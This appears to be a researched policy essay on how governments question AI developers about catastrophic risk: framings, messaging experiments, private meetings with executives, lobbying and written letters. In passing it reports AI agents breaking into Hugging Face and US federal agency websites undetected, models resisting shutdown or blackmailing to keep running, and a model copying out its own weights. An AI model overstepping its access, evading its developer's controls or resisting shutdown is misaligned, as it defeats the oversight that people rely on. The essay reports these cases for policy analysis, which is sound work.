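Security concerns have moved governments that warnings of extinction did not. Trump has repeatedly called warnings of existential risk overblown. But after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly, members of his administration began to say that some regulation might be prudent. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* recounts that this led to an executive order providing for 30 days of voluntary government oversight before a model's deployment. Britain had already moved towards the security framing in 2025,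 when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name.

The national security argument appeals partly because officials can picture the attacker and test for the danger. A laboratory can measure whether a model finds a way into a computer network, and the government may know things about hostile states that the company does not, so both sides gain from talking. There are also real victims. In the session where he warned about loss of control, Burnham disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which had taken some services offline. The authorities had not yet worked out who was responsible.

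The framing long had an obvious gap because it assumed a human enemy. The Hugging Face break-in weakened that assumption, since the attackers were the developer's own AI agents. By September, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) described lawmakers in both parties floating proposals amid growing concern that developers were losing control of their models.

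Secrecy is a continuing drawback of questioning developers on national security grounds. Officials can classify the answers, which protects dangerous details but also keeps the findings from the public, most legislators and many allies. A security agency may also want the capability for itself, which would give it the same conflict as the Pentagon.

### The race with China

Rivalry with China is the strongest framing in Washington. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Vice President JD Vance has warned European allies against "partnering with such regimes", which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites as part of a story about democratic and authoritarian ways of governing technology.

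Questioning developers on the grounds of rivalry with China can yield useful answers about spies, stolen weights and chip exports. When the questions turn to safety, the companies tend to start telling the government what they need in order to win. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, major developers' replies to the administration's request for views on its AI Action Plan showed how thoroughly they had adopted the national security argument. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI race* found that industry and security figures were using the race to resist regulation on competition and data privacy. Both sources are critical of the framing, but neither shows that the rivalry is imaginary.

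Trump and his allies cite the race with China as part of a broader case against alarm about AI. They argue that people decide what technology does and have no reason to be passive about it. "We do not surrender to fears about what technologies will do to us," Trump said at the launch of a government website on 29 September. In a post quoted in LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*, he says the state already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He holds that his administration has used this power to stop AI companies from doing harm, and that a strong and smart president is therefore the only guardrail AI needs. He argues that new rules would slow American firms while China carried on, and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The American economy increasingly depends on AI-driven growth, and in his view communities that refuse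 data centres are choosing to become "backwards and poor". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was milder about rules, saying that Congress should look for "the right balance" and should not "hyper-regulate this, because we'll lose the race to China".

Events in the days before the White House gathering provided evidence both for and against this case. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had failed its internal safety tests, which is what self-regulation is meant to achieve. It also disclosed that its agents had got into the websites of three US federal agencies and that its own controls had missed this.

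China's domestic rules are also relevant to the argument about speed. Chinese developers must register public-facing models with the government and test them before release (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Each model is asked thousands of questions, many of them politically sensitive, and must answer at least 90% "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. This supports the claim that compulsory testing slows companies down, but undermines the idea that only the West burdens its developers. The rule also doesn't explain why China was behind in the first place, since its best models already trailed American ones when the rule took effect in mid-2023.

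Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the United States is in a race but draws the opposite conclusion. He told Fox News that the way to stay ahead is to "make sure that you don't roll the dice on public safety", because a major accident would set the country back. An official addressing a hawkish audience can use this argument, though Clark's company would benefit if people believed it.

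Americans seem to care about winning the AI race, but less than their leaders do. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that public opinion broadly matched the White House's view of AI development as a race. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults, and only 22% thought it not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported that when voters were made to choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, described a similar result from a poll commissioned by a campaign for artists.

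### Public trust and economic growth

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to the subject through an inquiry into Britain's economic strategy for AI, which it was finishing when it summoned the four developers in September 2026. Its chairman, Liam Byrne, told them that trust was the core issue in both the safety and the economic evidence. The reasoning is that firms and households will not adopt a technology they distrust, so Britain needs the safeguards to get the growth.

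The committee's planned topics had little to do with productivity. They included whether companies should submit models to independent tests before release, and whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by AI and evidence that humans had lost control. The grounds for an inquiry do not have to match its questions. This committee oversees business policy, but it found a way within its remit to ask companies that want British customers about loss of control.

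The weakness of this framing is that people can trust a company whose models are unsafe. A company can win trust with a reassuring advertisement, and a government that measures success by public confidence may be content with that. Customers' confidence is also no evidence of the safety of models that a company uses only internally.

Trump has treated distrust as a matter of presentation. He said in September that artificial intelligence had a branding problem because "artificial" sounded fake, and that the government would call it "super intelligence" instead. The new term appeared the same day in an executive order about a website that will help people get passports and book campsites. The Commerce Department's testing body has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press put its budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an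 eighth of AISI's.

Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, as Jacob Coxon did in his resignation post. Because of the change, if an American official asks a company about the risks of "super intelligence", its lawyers can choose to answer about a customer-service chatbot. For anyone drafting questions, it is safer to describe the capability than to use the word.

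### Experiments on framing

Only one of the experiments here tested framing on people in government. In Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), a leading AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received a randomly assigned message containing a story about AI, expert information with fact sheets, or, as the control, a plain description of the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics, at random. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on a link, registered for a webinar or attended one.

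Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to rank one above the other. The ethical framing did as well as the competitive one. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that party made no difference. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Legislatures with more staff engaged more, as did states that had not yet legislated on AI.

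The result is encouraging for an official with a complicated technical worry, because one concrete case seems to get attention about as well as a briefing. But the percentages are relative to the control group, so if few offices clicked on the plain email, a 34% increase would mean only a few extra offices. Clicking on an email is also a much smaller step than writing to a company. The emails were sent before ChatGPT's release and did not test extinction as a framing.

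Campaigners have tested how the public responds to warnings of extinction, which do badly against other messages about AI. In October 2025, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages, drawn from a set of 18 on six themes. Jobs and children ranked highest and existential risk lowest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The method only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked message may still persuade people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, and they recommend the themes that ranked highest.

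A British trial had a similar result for extinction but a different one for jobs. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research group, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, jobs 58 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. In an online experiment by Brodeur, negative environmental messages also increased support for regulation, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them.

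Longer exposure may have a different effect. In March 2026, 89 people completed the same survey before and after a Harvard event about a book that predicts human extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among those new to the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while a fifth of the self-described experts lowered theirs. The audience chose to attend and there was no comparison group, so this is weak evidence of how other people would respond.

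GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an early experiment in which most messages about an arms race barely changed Americans' preferences. One message, however, produced a 27% reduction in agreement that the country should invest more in military AI.

This evidence is more useful to a campaigner than to a minister, because a government questioning a company needs a truthful answer, and none of the experiments measured how a company's answer depends on the grounds given for the question. The essay on extinction messages itself credits the campaign group ControlAI, a team of three, with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by talking about catastrophe. That is an anecdote, but it is a reason to doubt that a message that fails with the public must also fail with legislators.

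### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have objected to the extinction framing since it first reached heads of government. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics argue that fear of extinction crowds out concern about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and that it suits the companies. These two claims need different evidence. On the second, The Wire Science asked why the people who build and profit from AI were leading calls to worry about its existential risk, and suggested that pointing to a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with the harm they already cause.

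Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first part in three experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 3,000 participants, split equally between Britain and the United States, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those harms were.

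| Effect of reading about existential risk | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

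The correction accounts for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, since some will look significant by chance. Doomsday headlines made people somewhat more worried about doomsday and did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The fall of 0.42 fits the critics' prediction and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in calling the distraction claim "simply" untrue.

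The experiment measured what people worried about minutes after reading five headlines. People can worry about several risks at once, but a committee has limited time to ask about them. If MPs spend all of a two-hour session with a chief executive on superintelligence, they cannot also ask about biased hiring software, however concerned they remain. None of these studies measured that kind of crowding out, and it is the version of the objection that a committee chair should take seriously.

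The companies' interests differ. OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a coordinated slowdown, while Nvidia and Meta did not support one and have argued against heavy regulation. If fear of extinction were simply good for business, Nvidia would probably encourage it too. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic also warned investors about existential risks to humanity in the prospectus for its share offering. A company has little reason to frighten potential investors, although such a warning also protects it if they sue. The suspicion that developers emphasize extinction out of self-interest still has some force, because a developer may prefer to discuss a distant danger, on which it is the leading expert, rather than a present one for which it might have to pay damages.

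But a motive for saying something is not evidence that it is false. If a danger is large enough, a government should look into it even when the probability is low and the person who raises it has something to sell. Officials can deal with the self-interest by choosing questions where a bad answer would hurt the company. An executive risks nothing by answering "Do you worry about extinction?" It is riskier to answer "Which of your agents acted outside their permissions this year, and whom did you tell?", which covers both present harm and loss of control in one agenda item.

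## Meeting executives in private

A chief executive is more likely to give an answer that could damage the company when no rival, reporter or shareholder can hear it. This is one reason heads of government have often raised catastrophic risk with AI companies in private instead of writing a letter or leaving the questions to a committee. The companies rarely refuse these meetings because they benefit from them too.

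### What a private meeting can and cannot do

A phone call to an executive is the fastest way for a government to question a developer. Andy Burnham reached Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis on a Saturday and drew on the conversations in public the following Monday. By contrast, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A chief executive also has the authority to postpone a release, whereas policy staff can only explain why it is going ahead.

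Executives speak more or less candidly depending on who else is listening. An executive will not describe a failed safety test in front of three competitors, so group meetings are better for delivering a common message than for asking probing questions. Officials can ask those questions in one-to-one calls, but such calls also make it easier for executives to tell different governments different things.

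Because a private meeting leaves no record, a minister who received a false assurance may be unable to show later what the executive said. The executive is not under oath. A knowingly false statement to a US federal official can still be a crime, but a prosecutor would have to prove what was said. Nobody outside the meeting can spot mistakes in the executive's answers. A minister who learns something alarming may also be unable to repeat it without breaking confidentiality and losing access to the executive.

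### The White House, 4 May 2023

Ten senior officials, led by Vice President Kamala Harris, met four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden dropped in to tell them they had a fundamental responsibility to make products safe before release. In its official summary, the White House (2023) listed three subjects of discussion: the need for companies to be more open with policymakers and the public about their systems, for outsiders to be able to evaluate those systems, and for the systems to be protected from malicious attackers.

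Officials also asked the companies to follow two non-binding government documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. The readout covers safety, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values but does not mention extinction or loss of control. *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023) similarly lists threats to security alongside threats to civil rights and faith in democracy.

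The executives promised only to "continue engaging". That morning, before the meeting, the White House had announced that several developers would open their systems to public evaluation at DEF CON 31, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. CFO Dive listed Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. The companies must therefore have agreed to the exercise before the meeting. The meeting more plausibly contributed to the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which covered testing and security and which all four companies joined.

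### Downing Street, 24 May 2023

Altman and Amodei were in London less than three weeks later, this time with Hassabis. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) describes the three posing for photographs with Rishi Sunak in his private office before joining him and his officials at the table in the cabinet room. Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, was there too.

The public account is the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by the Prime Minister and the executives, so the companies endorsed the official account of their own questioning. It is more direct about the worst outcomes than the White House readout, listing risks that ranged from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". The group also discussed safety measures the companies were considering and ways to cooperate internationally. The statement does not attribute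 views on these topics to any of the three executives individually.

The executives agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI. Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in June. This meeting had the clearest consequences of the four, although the taskforce already existed and the idea of a summit was years old.

Two days later Sunak met Pichai, whose company owns Google DeepMind, at a government office in Darlington. The UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) reports that Sunak thanked Pichai for Google's role in British technology and that they discussed opportunities for growth. The government has to expect Google to connect this discussion of investment with the one about existential threats that its subsidiary had attended that week.

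### Vance's call, April 2026

JD Vance had championed AI deregulation until a White House briefing on Claude Mythos Preview. He then held a conference call with executives including Altman, Amodei, Nadella, Pichai and Elon Musk, according to TheWrap, which drew on other outlets' reports. Harris had met the first four three years earlier.

The reported message, "We all need to work together on this", was an appeal rather than a question. Asking much more would have been hard with five competitors on the call. The evidence had come from the briefing beforehand.

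The administration then reportedly asked Anthropic to stop widening access to the model, which about 40 companies already had. It had reason to worry about access, because Bloomberg reported in the week of Vance's call that unauthorised users had reached the model through an outside vendor. The White House also considered formal oversight but settled for the voluntary 30-day review. A private request can restrict a dangerous model within days, faster than any legislature could. But it has no stated legal basis, criteria or end date, and a company that objects has nowhere to appeal.

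Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a different approach and called in the heads of large American banks, which had no AI model to defend and would suffer from the attacks.

### Burnham's calls, 28 November 2026

Burnham asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their research, how much the pace of progress worried them and what governments should do. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* gives the date of the calls, and LBC added that a call with Altman would follow. These questions are better than those in the earlier readouts because the first asks for facts that only the company has. The third is riskier because it invites a company to write its own rules, and it is safe only if the Prime Minister also asks other people.

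10 Downing Street published the questions but not the answers. It reported that Burnham had concluded from his conversations with "the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI labs" that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement. Readers cannot tell how much of that judgement came from government scientists and how much from two men who run AI companies. Burnham had the institute's letter published, so readers can check its caveats, but they cannot check what the executives said on the calls.

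On the Monday he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and proposed four guardrails for an international agreement. One is that developers be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. He also asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. The announcement came so soon after the calls that officials had probably already drafted most of it.

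None of the public accounts of these four meetings reports a single answer from a named executive. They differ in what else they disclose.

| Meeting | Form of the account | Officials named | What the executives undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, May 2023 | Official readout | Ten, plus the President | To keep engaging |
| Downing Street, May 2023 | Joint statement with the companies | Sunak and Smith | To work with the taskforce |
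| Vance's call, April 2026 | Press reports | Vance | Nothing reported |
| Burnham's calls, November 2026 | One paragraph in a news release | Burnham | Nothing reported |

### What the companies gain

Executives who meet a head of government can influence which problems the government works on. They may also learn what it plans to do, and they can use a photograph of the meeting to show customers and investors how important they are. These gains are legitimate up to a point, since a government that refused to hear from developers would make worse rules. The danger is regulatory capture, in which public policy shifts towards the interests of the companies it is meant to govern.

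For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how policy might be captured in the United States. The interviews covered what captured policy would look like, which companies were influencing the process, and how.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
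| Academic capture (influence over researchers) | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The experts worried mostly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. The study measures the informed opinion of seventeen people, so it cannot show how often a channel works, and a channel that many of them raised may just be the easiest to notice. The study still helps identify what to look for in a private meeting, where within an hour an executive can propose agenda items, control what the minister learns and benefit from the minister's respect.

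The 2023 Downing Street meeting may partly fit the pattern. Sunak and the executives discussed international cooperation, he held a summit that autumn, and Britain still had no law on frontier AI three years later. But his white paper had rejected early legislation two months before the meeting, and ministers had their own worries about investment. The meeting also led the companies to cooperate with a testing body that has since published uncomfortable findings about their models.

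Lobbying records miss this kind of contact. In its US federal disclosures, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's figure rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Those sums are small for companies of their size, and a chief executive's call with a vice president may add nothing to them. Britain's statutory register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so a company's own staff do not appear on it. Counts of meetings are a better measure. For its report *Byte by Byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, used the European Commission's records to count meetings on AI between senior officials and outsiders that year. It found 97, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

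Commercial ties give the companies another advantage. The UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth* announced a partnership with Google DeepMind that included an automated research laboratory in Britain, early access to scientific tools for British researchers and possible AI systems for civil servants and teachers. DSIT's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, signed by the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and by Hassabis, states that the agreement will neither help nor harm the company in future procurement. That clause addresses unfair treatment of other bidders, but not a minister's reluctance to upset a partner.

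Anthropic and OpenAI have similar agreements. In March 2026, an MP asked whether any of the three agreements contained specific, measurable deliverables. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government had signed them "to support industry cooperation" and referred the MP to the published texts.

Former ministers can also be useful to the companies. After Sunak stepped down as Leader of the Opposition, Anthropic approached him about a paid, part-time job as a senior adviser. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vets jobs for former ministers, reported in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) that he had no one-to-one meetings with the company as Prime Minister and had dealt with it directly only at the May 2023 roundtable. The committee saw no sign that he had made any decision in the hope of a reward, but it still thought that people could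 reasonably see the appointment as giving Anthropic "unfair access and influence".

It therefore barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic, or starting any contact on the company's behalf, for two years after he left office. Sunak said the work was internal and that he would donate his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife. That ban ended in July 2026, shortly before AI became a top priority for the Prime Minister again. A separate parliamentary ban on paid lobbying still applies to Sunak for as long as he is an MP.

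### Do companies that ask for restraint mean it?

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI capability was advancing faster than research on alignment (making models act as people intend) and interpretability (understanding what happens inside them). Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes the central claim, that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment research. Amodei thought a modest slowdown would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He compared such a slowdown to Cold War caps on missiles, which limited the potential destruction but left each side with a deterrent.

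ABC News set out Amodei's proposals. The leading developers should give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops. They should also agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from democratic governments. Those governments should seek agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China. Amodei thought the most achievable of these agreements was a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought joint testing of models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but the other proposals depend on other developers and governments.

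Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Others were suspicious from the start. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, described a debate ranging from talk of the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Coxon had already insisted that the researchers' fear was "not a marketing stunt".

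There are good reasons for suspicion. In most industries, an agreement among leading companies on how fast to improve their products would look like a cartel. A cap on progress could preserve the leaders' positions, and a warning that a product may change the world also advertises it. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, 68 days after the essay. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) put the price at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and reported that the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, which would have brought them about $1.9 billion. The company received about $79.4 billion from the offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

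However, the essay may have had little to do with that price. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, which gave investors reason to buy without the essay. Coxon's resignation explains the essay's timing at least as well as the share sale does.

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, is a better test than the essay because a company can be sued over misleading statements in it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that the prospectus's risk factors also include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that risk factors took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Long lists of risks are normal in such filings, according to a finance professor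 quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But few companies warn that their product might resist being shut down or blackmail people to keep itself running.

The same document suggests a selfish reason for Anthropic to want its rivals restrained. It warns that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. So the company could believe everything in the essay and still profit if its proposals were adopted.

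The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found less alarm in the prospectus than in the essay. On his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly, will not slow down on its own, and treats recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan, without which it would lose to competitors. If he is right, Amodei asked governments to limit the speed of the same recursive self-improvement that his company told investors it must achieve. The two positions are compatible, since a company may want all developers to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, but they mean that Anthropic's restraint depends on an agreement that does not exist.

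On the day of the listing, Amodei seemed to promise more. He said Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and would not bend to business or political pressure. That sounds unconditional, so a minister could usefully ask him which statement the company will follow if a competitor pulls ahead, and who decides what is necessary. *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca*, in Polish Express, reported soon afterwards that Anthropic was delaying its next model for safety checks. That would be strong evidence that Anthropic meant the promise, but it needs a better source than a small news site.

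Anthropic's treatment of AISI is harder to reconcile with the essay. Reports that the company had withheld its latest model from the institute appeared days before Amodei offered outsiders employee-like access. The White House's request to keep new models from the British may explain this, in which case the reason was political rather than commercial.

OpenAI's record is mixed too. In 2026 it put off its own share offering while it worked on safety, a costly step for a company. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that pausing training in September hurt it competitively. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would start work inside the company. But Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access falls well short of what Altman had pledged.

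Meta and Nvidia did not support a coordinated slowdown, Huo reported for NPR, which disclosed that Anthropic is one of its funders. Nvidia's commercial interest is enough to explain its position, because a slowdown might leave its chips unsold. Nvidia was also one of the companies due to buy shares in a $26 billion private placement alongside Anthropic's offering, so it presumably did not expect the essay to do the business much harm. Meta's interest is less obvious. A company with weaker models might welcome time to catch up, or it might fear rules that would keep it behind. The disagreement cannot prove that Anthropic is sincere, because companies in different positions profit from different rules.

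The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI probably believe the danger is serious, and they prefer remedies that would let them keep their lead. Jones thought governments had to step in whichever account was true, and an official can likewise leave the question of motive open. It is more useful to ask what a company will do even if nobody else does, and to write down its forecasts. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. By September 2027 a government will know how good that forecast was, and it should judge his next one accordingly.

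### Safeguards

British departments already publish lists of ministers' meetings, but the lists appear late and contain little detail. The DSIT (2026) list for October to December 2025 is dated 24 March 2026, more than five months after its first entry. It describes one meeting with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, as "To discuss AI infrastructure". By contrast, when Burnham held a call with President Macron and other leaders on 9 November, the UK government published a press release about it the same day. Calls with the heads of frontier developers deserve at least a same-day press release too.

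A useful readout would list everyone present and give the questions as the minister asked them. It would note which ones the executive declined to answer and list any documents promised, with dates. It would also record who proposed each agenda item, since agenda-setting was the channel that Wei's experts raised most often. The answers can stay confidential where they would help an attacker or expose a trade secret. Publishing the questions does little to reduce candour if the executive knows in advance that it will happen. The government should write the readout alone, not jointly with the companies as Sunak did.

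Civil servants should attend the meeting or join the call, including one who takes notes and one who understands the technology well enough to notice an evasive answer. Officials who negotiate partnerships or purchases with the same company should not take part. The next day, the private office can send the executive a short letter setting out what it understood him to say and asking for corrections. If he makes none, the government has a written record of the conversation that he has not disputed.

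Ministers should also hear from critics in the same week, before the executives' account shapes policy. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders about AI in July 2023, two months after she met the chief executives and in the same month that the companies made their voluntary commitments. Suitable critics include researchers the companies do not fund, former employees such as Coxon, and people who would bear the damage, such as the bankers Bessent consulted. Ministers should ask them the same questions they ask the executives, including what governments ought to do. Most of these critics cannot contradict a company about a model they have never seen. Former employees sometimes can, so the minister's office should ask early whether a confidentiality agreement prevents them from speaking.

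## Writing questions with a deadline

A written question avoids the main weakness of a private call because both sides have a record of the questions and replies. Sending one takes almost no authority. Ministers, committee chairs and ordinary legislators all write to frontier developers, and the company may lawfully ignore the letter unless a statute requires an answer. In the best-documented cases, the companies replied, though sometimes late and to only some of the questions.

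### Why a company answers

A company that receives a letter has to consider what the sender could do next. On 10 August 2026, a group of House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins their models had carried out during tests. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* that members of the minority party cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena. On the same day, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) therefore asked the Speaker of the House, who can arrange hearings, to have the chief executives questioned under oath.

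Developers are under more pressure to answer a letter from a committee chair, because the chair may be able to follow up with a subpoena. Misleading a chair is also riskier, because the federal law against false statements covers congressional investigations only when a committee or similar body has authorised them. It may not apply to answers given to a group of members who write on their own. The British committee's letters of 22 September 2026 came with a summons.

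Prosecutors can also threaten court penalties for destroying evidence. State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI on 4 August to preserve its records on the safety of its model testing, and warned of these "spoliation sanctions". A demand like this should go out before any list of questions, because a company may routinely delete logs.

A letter is awkward to ignore even when the sender can't compel an answer. The sender can publish it, reporters will ask for the reply, and answering lets the company give its own account publicly. According to CFO Dive, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced in June that they had confidentially filed to go public, so they had future shareholders to reassure, although nothing shows that this is why they replied.

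The House Democrats gave the two companies 14 days to reply. Anthropic replied on the last day, and OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August. The delay drew some criticism, but it let OpenAI publish its own technical report first and refer the members to it.

One deadline rarely suits every question. A company can say within days when it discovered an incident and whom it told, but working out why a model behaved as it did may take months. If a letter sets the same date for both, the company can plausibly reply that everything must wait for the investigation.

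### The British request of 2023

The first large exercise of this kind had no legal force at all. In the autumn of 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. The request covered nine practices:

- deciding in advance how to respond as models become more dangerous, which the government called responsible capability scaling
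- evaluating models and attacking them to find weaknesses
- sharing information about models with governments and others
- protecting model weights and other secrets
- giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities
- marking AI-generated material
- researching the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- checking the data used for training

The deadline was the summit, which opened on 1 November. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published answers by 27 October, and Inflection AI, a smaller American developer, also answered. On 27 October the government also published a detailed account of what each practice might involve, which it presented as options rather than requirements.

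Outside reviewers, including a group at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, compared the companies' answers with that menu within days. They broadly put Anthropic and OpenAI near the top and Amazon and Meta near the bottom. The companies differed most on capability scaling, because Anthropic had published a full policy on it in September while most of the others had little to show. The scores call for some caution because the companies may have written their answers before seeing the detailed menu, and reviewers can tell from reading a policy how complete it is but not whether anyone follows it.

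The British government did not publish its own grades, and it could not make a company fill gaps in its answers. But the common list of headings let outsiders compare the seven responses. The request also led to a more lasting commitment at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are their policies on what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous capability.

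### The spring letters on espionage

On 29 April 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks wrote to nine American companies about Chinese spying. The committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards* lists the recipients, which include the best-known developers and two newer firms, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The letter's text in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), from Banks's office, sets a deadline of 26 May for nine answers, but Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) gave it as 20 May.

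Some of the questions were well made. The senators asked how many people had direct or indirect privileged access to model weights and how that number had changed. They asked what each company would tell the government if it suspected a theft, and added that a company without a notification policy should "please state so and explain why". That wording makes it harder for a company to pass off a blank answer as an oversight. They also asked the same about a company's own model trying to copy out its weights or acting against its operator's intent in a way that threatened national security. The senators were writing about spies, but they asked this question about loss of control about ten weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

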